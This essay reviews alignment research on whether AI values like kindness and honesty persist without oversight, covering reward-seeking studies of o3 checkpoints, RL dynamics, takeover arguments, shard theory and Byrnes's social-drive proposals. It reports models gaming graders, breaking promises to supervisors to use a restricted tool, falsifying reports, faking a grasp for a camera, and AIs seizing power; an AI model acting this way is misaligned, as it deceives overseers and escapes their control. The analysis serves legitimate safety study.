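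In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what an AI needs to function well, rather than using a ready-made questionnaire. They sorted the answers into six themes, including performance, social good, and ethics and responsibility, then compared how 75 models and 376 people prioritised them. Most models ranked the themes in the same order as people did, though some exaggerated the differences in priority between themes. Larger, newer and more capable models were not consistently closer to people's priorities.

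The participants judged an ideal AI, so the study doesn't measure whether they or the models were kind. Lau and colleagues also warn that what models say about good behaviour may differ from what they do, and cite earlier research that found such gaps. In Myers and Everett's terms, the study is mostly about moral competence rather than moral motivation.

Another study casts doubt on whether the names of values mean the same for models as for people. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended character. They trained four small open models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the others, using 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant situations, and training it to be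 patient raises this to 70%. The training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap:

(.70 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .25

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely helped, with a correlation of .05. The similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of .45 out of a possible maximum of about .89. So a developer who trains a model to be kind can't tell from written descriptions which other values will change. The paper mentions evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. However, a computer program judged how similar the descriptions were, and a psychologist might have predicted more from them.

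Researchers could test whether a benevolence questionnaire measures benevolence in models by checking whether models with higher scores also help more when helping interferes with finishing a task. Until someone shows that they do, high scores are poor evidence that a model is benevolent.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning might give a model values like those of Jack, the treasurer who is honest because an auditor checks his accounts. In training, the auditor's counterpart is the grader, the process that scores what the model does. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it works out what the grader rewards and acts accordingly.

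Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game. The program hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could cheat on a programming task, but not do so because it predicts that the grader would probably catch it. Its behaviour would be faultless, so developers couldn't detect the reward-seeking by watching it.

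*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model is motivated more by its score or by what OpenAI's leaders want. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at all costs. The first copy should be more honest if the leaders' wishes matter more to the model, and the second should be more honest if its score does.

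The documents have to mention both the grader and the user. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it assumed users would like it too. The researchers also avoided simply telling the model what the grader wanted, because capable models can recognise this as a test. When they tried it on GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

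They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
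|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the documents' description of the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version could keep its promises very reliably, but it mostly did so when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded.

Across 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew with training, even on trivial matters such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Its responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the late version wasn't just better at applying what it read, since that should have strengthened its responses to the other conflicts too. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose motives they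 knew. For example, beliefs about the grader had an effect of 86 percentage points in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat, and 33 in the original model.

The results don't describe the public version of o3, because OpenAI normally adds safety training. Most tests were about programming, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning, and the trend varied in strength across tests. But in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the late version's honesty also depended more on the grader than the early version's did. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps just by mentioning honesty so often. The researchers also can't rule out an unnoticed difference in how the documents portrayed the grader and the leaders.

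At least one attempt to repeat the finding has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji, who was taking a course on AI safety, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had less of this training than o3, or something about OpenAI's tasks or graders may have caused the original result. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model more reward-seeking, but nobody knows how often it does.

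If an AI's kindness worked like the late version's honesty, it might stop when grading stops. Højmark and colleagues point out that people can't rely on a reward-seeking model when grading is absent or no longer influences it. A superhuman AI might be in that situation permanently.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, and tests it on a range of models and training methods. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

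Training on more varied tasks can favor general strategies over narrow ones. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step strengthens whatever strategy succeeded. With ten equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is strengthened 100 times, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards is strengthened 1,000 times. With 500 kinds, the trick is strengthened only twice, and the general strategy still 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. In that model, each time the starting frequency of reward-seeking falls tenfold, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

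A sincere wish to do what the developers intend is, like reward-seeking, a general strategy. If the grader always rewarded what the developers wanted, training would reward both strategies equally often. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly rewards cheating in 20 of 1,000 training steps, and each reward raises the odds of the strategy behind it by 10%. Reward-seeking then gets 20 more rewards than sincerity, and its odds relative to sincerity grow by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Even occasional mistakes can matter over a long training run, so developers have good reason to find and fix them.

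The framework can help researchers measure such pressures, but only on traits they can recognise, and sincerity and reward-seeking often look the same. It also covers how common a trait becomes during training, not what an AI with that trait would do once it was superhuman.

### Alien drives and safe instruction-following

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high scores, rather than a desire for reward. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the rest of their argument. In their view, such an AI would most want a world that is nearly worthless by human standards,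 and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

Carlsmith doubts that AI drives will be so alien. Natural selection couldn't make people care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. But a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harmlessness in pretraining, so later rewards can teach it to value them. He accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it. But he thinks people who become more worried when AIs behave badly in unfamiliar situations should also become less worried when AIs behave well in them.

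His main reply is that an AI with strange motives could still be safe. If developers wanted an AI to run the whole future by itself, its values would have to be almost exactly right. He would rather they built AIs that follow instructions safely, which mainly requires the AI to refuse options such as deceiving people or seizing power. The AI's reasons for refusing matter less, because different motives can lead to the same behavior.

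How much error is tolerable depends on how often the AI is tempted. If an AI has ten independent opportunities to seize power and a 99.9% chance of refusing each one, it will refuse all ten about 99% of the time. With 1,000 opportunities, that falls to about 37%. Real refusals wouldn't be independent, because an AI with a firm rule might always refuse, while one that had found a loophole might use it at every opportunity.

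Carlsmith admits that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that an AI with long-term goals might find harmful plans that its rules don't forbid. He mostly places his hopes in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

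Research on reward-seeking, most of it published since Carlsmith's essay, creates difficulties for both sides. Any student would recognise the desire for a good mark, so it fits poorly with the picture of alien drives. But Carlsmith's argument depends on AIs refusing harmful options even when nobody is grading them, and the late version of o3 broke most of its promises when it had learned that the grader would reward this. So far, his argument gives good reason not to assume that an AI without human motives must be dangerous, but it offers little reassurance about a superhuman AI.

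If Carlsmith is right about what safety requires, it might be more useful to study whether people keep promises and respect limits when they would gain by breaking them than to study kindness. In the experiments on anonymity, people were better at refraining from lying and stealing than at giving to strangers, but they had much less to gain than an AI that could seize power.

### Studying trained values directly

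AI systems already surpass people in parts of mathematics, so researchers can begin to study the values of highly capable minds without relying on evidence from people. Researchers can also run experiments on AI that would be impossible with children, because nobody can raise the same child twice with different rewards. For example, Højmark and colleagues were able to give opposite beliefs to two copies of one model.

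Most research on intelligence and kindness has the weakness of comparing different people. Lau and colleagues' comparison of 75 models has the same weakness, since the more capable models also came from different companies and had different training. Højmark and colleagues avoided it by following a single model as it changed, which is closer to what premise 2 is about. The model's honesty became more dependent on reward as its training went on.

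However, the model was gaining ability and receiving more rewards at the same time, so either could have caused the change. Developers could separate the two by training two copies of a model to the same level of ability, one with a careful grader and one with a grader that is easy to fool. If only the second copy became more reward-seeking, the grader would be the cause. If both did, greater ability or reinforcement learning in general would be a more likely cause.

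Reinforcement learning can also teach good traits that generalize beyond the training tasks. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and it improved on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 rounds of training with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per round. The model improved in subject areas it hadn't trained on and became harder to corrupt with prompts to play a bad character. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien think that their training data may not have been good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

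This is some of the most encouraging evidence that values can spread beyond the situations in which developers trained them. But a reward-seeking model might do well on truthfulness tests if it predicted that they rewarded truth. Researchers could check for this by applying Højmark and colleagues' method before and after the training. If the model became more truthful and its truthfulness depended less on the grader, that would be much better evidence of an internalised norm.

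What a model learns can also depend on accidental features of its training. In one well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the training strongly affected what the agents pursued in the new environments. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for being kind in polite conversations might learn to be polite rather than kind.

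Goals may change even without further training. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study how agents that work alone for long periods can move away from their assigned goal. They note that this drift is hard to detect because it can be gradual and change behaviour only slightly. Whether an agent keeps an assigned goal is a simpler question than whether kindness lasts, but researchers can observe it directly instead of inferring it from human lives.

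These studies already deserve more weight than studies of people for predicting the next generation of AI systems, because they examine AI directly. But they can't completely replace human evidence. Most have examined only a few models, and developers change training methods so often that a result may be out of date within a year. Psychologists also have decades of evidence on how people behave with and without punishment, which can suggest what to test in AI.

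Direct studies of superhuman AI, like studies of people, can cover only a limited range of situations. An AI that proves theorems no mathematician could prove still runs on a company's computers, and the company can retrain it or switch it off. Researchers can make it appear to a model that nobody is grading it, but they can't safely test what it would do if people really had no power over it.

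## Studying how human values form instead of extrapolating

Nobody can safely test what an AI would do with real power over people, so developers need some other reason to expect it to be kind. If they knew what causes kindness in people, they might be able to build the same cause into an AI and check that it had the same effect.

### Turner and Pope's argument

Turner and Pope made this case in 2022, when many AI safety researchers worked mainly from theory. One standard exercise was to design an AI that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so researchers could set aside the complexity of human values and ask how to make an AI care about anything real at all. Turner thought the researchers' ideas were far too specific for the evidence behind them. He compared them to a friend's suggestion that you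 look for your lost phone at an exact latitude and longitude in Argentina.

Turner would study people who already care about diamonds, and would approach kindness the same way. People are the only known general intelligences that care about each other. Millions of children come to care about others despite differences in genes, culture and experience, so something must cause it. Researchers who look for that cause know it exists, whereas a problem invented by a theorist may have no solution. Once they understand the cause, they can ask whether it would work in an AI.

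A common objection is that people care about each other because evolution favoured those who did, and developers won't evolve an AI in the same way. Turner answered that this reasoning would also prove that aeroplanes can't fly. Evolution explains why a mechanism exists but not how it works, and the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without repeating the evolution of birds.

One reader doubted that anyone cares about diamonds as a chemist defines them, suggesting that people want a scarce symbol of wealth, partly because of clever marketing. If so, diamond lovers don't show that a mind can care about a crystal structure. Similarly, human kindness shows that a mind of human ability can care about others, but the mechanism behind it might not work in a superhuman mind. Another reader suspected that human kindness depends on a delicate balance between many crude drives, which evolution took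 a very long time to adjust. Copying one or two of those drives could then produce something quite unlike a person.

### How shard theory explains a child's values

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's guess at how human values form. It assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it.

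Suppose a hungry baby has an inborn circuit that rewards the taste of sugar. By chance, she grabs a pouch of juice and drinks some. The reward strengthens what her brain was doing just before, so she becomes more likely to grab juice when she sees it. Later she learns that things still exist when she can't see them. When she then turns round to reach some juice behind her, the reward strengthens turning round too. After many such moments she has a collection of habits and plans that lead to juice. Turner and Pope call this collection a shard. It influences her most in situations like the ones that formed it, and it competes with her other shards.

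Reward created this shard, but the shard makes her want juice, because she was thinking of juice when she acted. If someone later offered her an electrode that would stimulate her sugar circuit directly, her juice shard would count against accepting, since she would expect to drink less juice afterwards. Turner and Pope think people resist becoming more tolerant of murder for the same reason. This argument resembles the one about Gandhi's pill, but it also covers an agent with many competing values. However, this resistance protects kindness only from changes the agent can foresee, and only while kindness still has enough influence to prevent them.

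Concern for others could form in much the same way if babies find smiles rewarding. Most of those rewards come face to face, so the theory predicts that people will care most about those in front of them. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby, yet few give the same amount to save a child far away. Similarly, if an AI's kindness came from conversations with individual users, that kindness might have little influence on its decisions about a power grid that serves ten million people.

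So far, shard theory mostly explains things people already knew. Turner and Pope admit they don't understand how the brain makes someone feel embarrassed about a drunken text message, a situation genes couldn't have specifically prepared us for. When a reader asked how simple rewards could lead to romantic jealousy, a defender of the theory could only speculate. One suggested test is whether children who can rely on adults' promises are more willing to wait for a bigger treat, but any theory in which children learn whom to trust would predict that they are.

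### If approval works for children, why not for AI?

If shard theory is right, raising a child resembles training an AI on human approval. One reader saw this as a problem, because such training can reward deception. In a well-known case, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to have picked the object up.

Turner replied that if the theory is true, this kind of learning is the only process known to have produced minds with values people can live with. Anyone who argues that it must fail in AI therefore has to explain why it doesn't fail in people. That is a fair demand, but the reader had a possible answer. People who try to deceive each other often get caught, like a boy who blames the dog for a broken vase, but an AI cleverer than its trainers might not get caught.

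The reader also argued that people become cooperative because they live among others whose feedback they can't ignore. Turner thought this feedback mattered because of its effect on the brain, and that developers could supply similar rewards directly. But developers would have to give accurate rewards until kindness became one of the AI's own values, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Birds and paintings

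Pope uses birds to argue that a mechanism can work far beyond the range in which people first observed it. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for aeroplanes. Until researchers know exactly why some people care about each other or about animals, Pope says, they can't rule out that a similar process would make an AI care about people.

Aerodynamics extends so far because engineers can write it as an equation. The lift from a wing is:

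lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The last term depends on the wing's shape and angle. If a wing can carry a 10-kilogram swan, a similar wing with 100 times the area, moving ten times as fast, can carry 10,000 times as much, or 100 tonnes. Feathers don't appear in the equation, so engineers know they can leave them out. They also know this simple scaling becomes unreliable near the speed of sound.

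No comparable equation exists for kindness. One reader told Pope that they had never seen a mechanistic, step-by-step explanation of anything in human psychology, and asked for an example. The objection is strong for kindness, though it may be too harsh on psychology as a whole, since scientists can predict quite precisely which mixtures of coloured light will look the same to most people. It also means that if Pope's standard requires a detailed mechanism before anyone can say that human kindness won't extend to a superhuman AI, it requires one before anyone can say that it will.

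In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope later said the best way to align AI would be for it to form values, as far as possible, through the same process as people. He suggested that developers could copy this process without fully understanding the values it produces, just as a painter can copy a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph would match the colours more exactly, but a painted copy would also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint.

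The painter in this analogy already knows how to paint, whereas developers would have to decide which parts of human development to copy. They might leave out hunger, sleep or years of dependence on a parent, and later find that one of these was essential. Pope thinks the process is already fairly similar, because brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller role for reward. But this doesn't show that they share the parts responsible for kindness.

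### The kindest of a thousand people

Pope also draws hope from how much people differ in kindness. Choosing one person from 1,000 takes about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1,000), because each bit halves the number of candidates. He argues that if so little selection can find someone much kinder than average, whatever produces human kindness could probably produce more of it.

Ten bits is the correct figure for choosing the kindest of 1,000 people, but it measures how selective the choice is, not how kind the chosen person is. The choice would take ten bits even if all 1,000 people were almost equally kind.

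The result also depends on how well researchers can measure kindness. Suppose their test has a reliability of .6, which means that 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 will be about 3.2 SD above average. Measurement error probably raised that score, so the best estimate of the top scorer's true standing is .6 × 3.2, or about 1.9 on the same scale. On average, she would be about as kind as the person a perfect test would pick from only 100 people, which is equivalent to about 6.6 bits of selection instead of ten.

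Part of a person's kindness may come from lucky circumstances, such as a patient grandmother, a secure job and few serious temptations. The kindness would be no less genuine, but developers couldn't reproduce it without knowing which circumstances mattered. Researchers who study twins often group all the non-genetic causes of differences between siblings into one category, which can include a teacher's encouragement, an ear infection in infancy and a misread test question.

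Variation also doesn't show how much room there is for improvement. People's eyesight varies greatly, but the sharpest human eyes are already close to the limit set by the spacing of their light-sensitive cells, and most of the variation comes from eyes that fall short of that limit. Chicken weight had much more room to change, and breeders have produced birds several times as heavy as 1950s chickens were at the same age. If most unkindness comes from something going wrong in development, kindness may be more like eyesight. Pope's calculation can't show whether kindness is more like eyesight or chicken weight.

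### When a causal result applies elsewhere

Even a well-tested cause of kindness in people might not have the same effect in an AI. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl have worked out when researchers can apply a causal result from one population to another, a problem they call transportability.

Suppose researchers in one town randomly assign some children to help look after toddlers. Afterwards, 70% of the helpers under ten and 50% of those aged ten to twelve share their sweets with a stranger. The two age groups are equally large, so the overall rate is 60%. In a second town, only 20% of the children are under ten. If the programme affects each age group in the same way there, the predicted rate is:

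(.20 × .70) + (.80 × .50) = .54

The general formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is sharing, z is a child's age group, and "do(x)" means the researchers assigned the programme instead of observing who chose it. The asterisks mark the second town. The formula weights the result for each age group in the first town by how common that group is in the second.

Now suppose that in a third town, 20% of the children are under ten, 50% are ten to twelve and 30% are teenagers. The researchers have never tried the programme on teenagers. The younger groups contribute 39 percentage points to the overall rate, and the teenagers could add anything from 0 to 30, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 39% to 69%. If all the children were teenagers, the formula would give a range from 0% to 100%.

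For a superhuman AI, z would have to include its ability, its architecture and whether anyone could punish it. The table compares these conditions with the closest human evidence.

| Condition of the AI | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman ability | Very able people | Minds beyond the human range |
| A different architecture | People with brain injuries, other primates | Minds that don't work like a primate's |
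| No enforcement | Experiments with anonymous choices | Lasting freedom from other people's power |

The AI would also meet all three conditions at once. Even perfect data on brilliant people and on people nobody could punish wouldn't show what happens in a mind that is both brilliant and impossible to punish, because each condition could change the effect of the other.

The formula also assumes that the cause works the same way in both populations once researchers account for z. If the toddlers in the second town were in nurseries with bored, irritable staff, the programme might have a different effect on children of the same age. In an AI, the cause itself might be different. A child who comforts a toddler feels the toddler relax in her arms, whereas an AI that wrote comforting messages might get only a score.

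An explanation of how kindness works could simplify the problem by showing that some differences don't matter. Engineers don't need to test wings of every material between feathers and aluminium, because they know from the lift equation what to measure. If researchers could show that concern for others depended on a certain kind of learning and not on general ability, they would have a reason to leave ability out of z. If they left it out without such an explanation, they would be assuming what they wanted to prove.

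### Byrnes's theory of compassion

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the idea of Approval Reward discussed earlier, has tried to work out how the brain produces compassion. He divides the brain into two systems. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes one as learning from experience during an animal's life, and the other as mostly hardwired and supplying the goals and rewards that shape this learning.

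In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes asks how the hardwired system could respond to a friend's happiness. The puzzle is the same as with the fear of death, because genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a happy friend. He thinks the solution starts with crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and the like. When one detects a person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. If the learning system produces a feeling in that moment, the hardwired system treats it as the other person's. Another circuit then makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's pain unpleasant, and does the opposite for enemies. With experience, just thinking about a person can set off the same process.

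This comes closer to the step-by-step explanation that Pope's critic wanted, but it is still a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors but much less confident about the circuit for compassion. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says his ideas need evidence from experiments and from maps of how neurons connect.

### Why compassion might last when nobody is there

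Byrnes's theory also suggests how compassion could persist without enforcement. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that would vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though he could never meet the aliens and nobody would find out. He then imagines an AI whose trainers reward only the behaviour they can see. Whenever it breaks a rule unnoticed and gets what it wants, it learns that secret rule-breaking works.

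According to Byrnes, people differ from this AI partly because they find the thought of suffering aliens unpleasant in itself. He also suggests that the brain updates its sense of who counts as a person only when it can see, hear or feel someone. On this view, people keep the compassion they learn around others even when they are alone. If he is right, concern for others need not fade just because they are far away.

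One commenter objected that for most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer without opposing slavery. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture and from reasoning that extends people's instincts. Byrnes accepts that compassion can fail even toward people nearby, and says that people sometimes shut out another person's suffering because it feels better. An AI with the same circuit could presumably learn to do this too.

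It is also hard to decide when an AI's desires should stop changing. If rewards keep changing them, the AI may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward, for example by threatening people until they praise it. If its desires stop changing, its old idea of human flourishing may not fit a world with new technology. Byrnes had no solution in 2025, but a year later he leaned towards letting the changes continue, as they do in people.

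### Building social drives into an AI

Byrnes is planning for a future AI that learns like a brain. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he guessed that language models would stop improving before they could run the world by themselves. He acknowledged that they were still improving then, and they have continued to improve since. If language models become superhuman first, developers will have to find out whether his ideas apply to them.

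Byrnes's latest plan, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), is to give the AI two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is pleased with you. According to his earlier essay on Approval Reward, this drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. He would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to provoke an enemy, though he isn't sure that the rest would work without them.

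He thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. In people, Approval Reward also leads to pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, which he hopes would restrain the AI. He expects sympathy of some intermediate strength to work, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm this pride and very weak sympathy would have no effect. Nobody knows what that strength is, and there may not be one that works in every situation.

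To build these drives, developers would first have to identify the AI's concepts of human emotions, perhaps by examining its internals after training it on a lot of video. They would then have to connect those concepts to its rewards and make it use them when it thought about people. The AI would also need to talk to people who could approve or disapprove of what it did. Unlike parents of teenagers, developers could choose whom the AI admired. But Byrnes doesn't have a full working model of human emotions and doesn't know how to get one soon.

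The AI might also care about the wrong things. People feel sympathy for teddy bears and none for bacteria, and an AI's sympathy could extend too far or not far enough.

In his December 2025 review, Byrnes worried most that human social instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. By July he thought that some kinds of pride could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. He used his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, which suggests that nothing would stop an AI from lying if it were too clever to get caught. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, so he concludes that he mainly fears failing to be an honest person.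 This is one man's account of his own mind, and he has never had the power that a superhuman AI might have.

He also warns that an AI trying to win a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest, which is easier to learn than honesty. He would prefer its honesty to come from a dislike of being confused, as he thinks his own did. The plan he prefers is to build a stubborn, truth-seeking AI that would advise people on surviving the arrival of superintelligence. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

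### How Byrnes differs from shard theory

Shard theory's proponents acknowledge that they took much of its neuroscience from Byrnes, and in both accounts people learn their values with the help of inborn rewards. Turner and Pope concentrate on how the learned values form and compete, and hope that fairly simple rewards, such as one for seeing smiles, are enough for kindness to begin developing. Byrnes concentrates on the rewards themselves, and thinks compassion needs rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking, because an agent rewarded only for its visible behaviour will learn to avoid being caught misbehaving.

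If simple rewards are enough, developers should mainly try to reward the right behaviour at the right time. But if Byrnes is right, they first have to design something like the brain's hardwired system.

That system may be hard to reconstruct from studies of children. In the discussion of Miller's critique, *The heritability of human values*, a commenter pointed out that inborn rewards change with age, as sex drive does at puberty. Byrnes next wants to study differences in personality, which he attributes partly to drives that are stronger in some people than in others. But comparing people can't show what would happen without a drive that everyone has.

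### What would count as a mechanism that carries over

A mechanism of value formation that carries over from people to AI would have to make correct predictions about both. It should predict which people, including those researchers haven't studied yet, will care about others who have no power over them. Researchers should also be able to describe it in terms that apply to a machine. For example, a programmer could try to build a system whose concern for others changes only when another person is present, but "a loving home" is too vague to build from.

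Researchers could then build AI agents with and without the mechanism, at several levels of ability, and give them all the same rewards. They would measure what share of its resources each agent spent helping weaker agents when it had good reason to believe nobody would find out. The table shows a hypothetical result that would be encouraging.

| | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
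| With the mechanism | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Without the mechanism | 30% | 15% | 4% |

In this example, agents without the mechanism become less kind as they become more capable, while agents with it hardly change. To check whether the mechanism was responsible, researchers could remove it from some of the capable agents and see if they became less kind. They could also run some agents a hundred times faster, or alone, to test Byrnes's worry that social instincts need a human pace and a human society.

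Even this result would cover only the abilities that researchers had tested. Any prediction about a far more capable AI would still be an extrapolation, but it would rest on a cause that had already worked in very different minds. Researchers would have more reason to trust it if they also correctly predicted where the mechanism would stop working. If the capable agents were generous only while they thought somebody might catch them, the mechanism would be of little use in an AI that nobody could catch.
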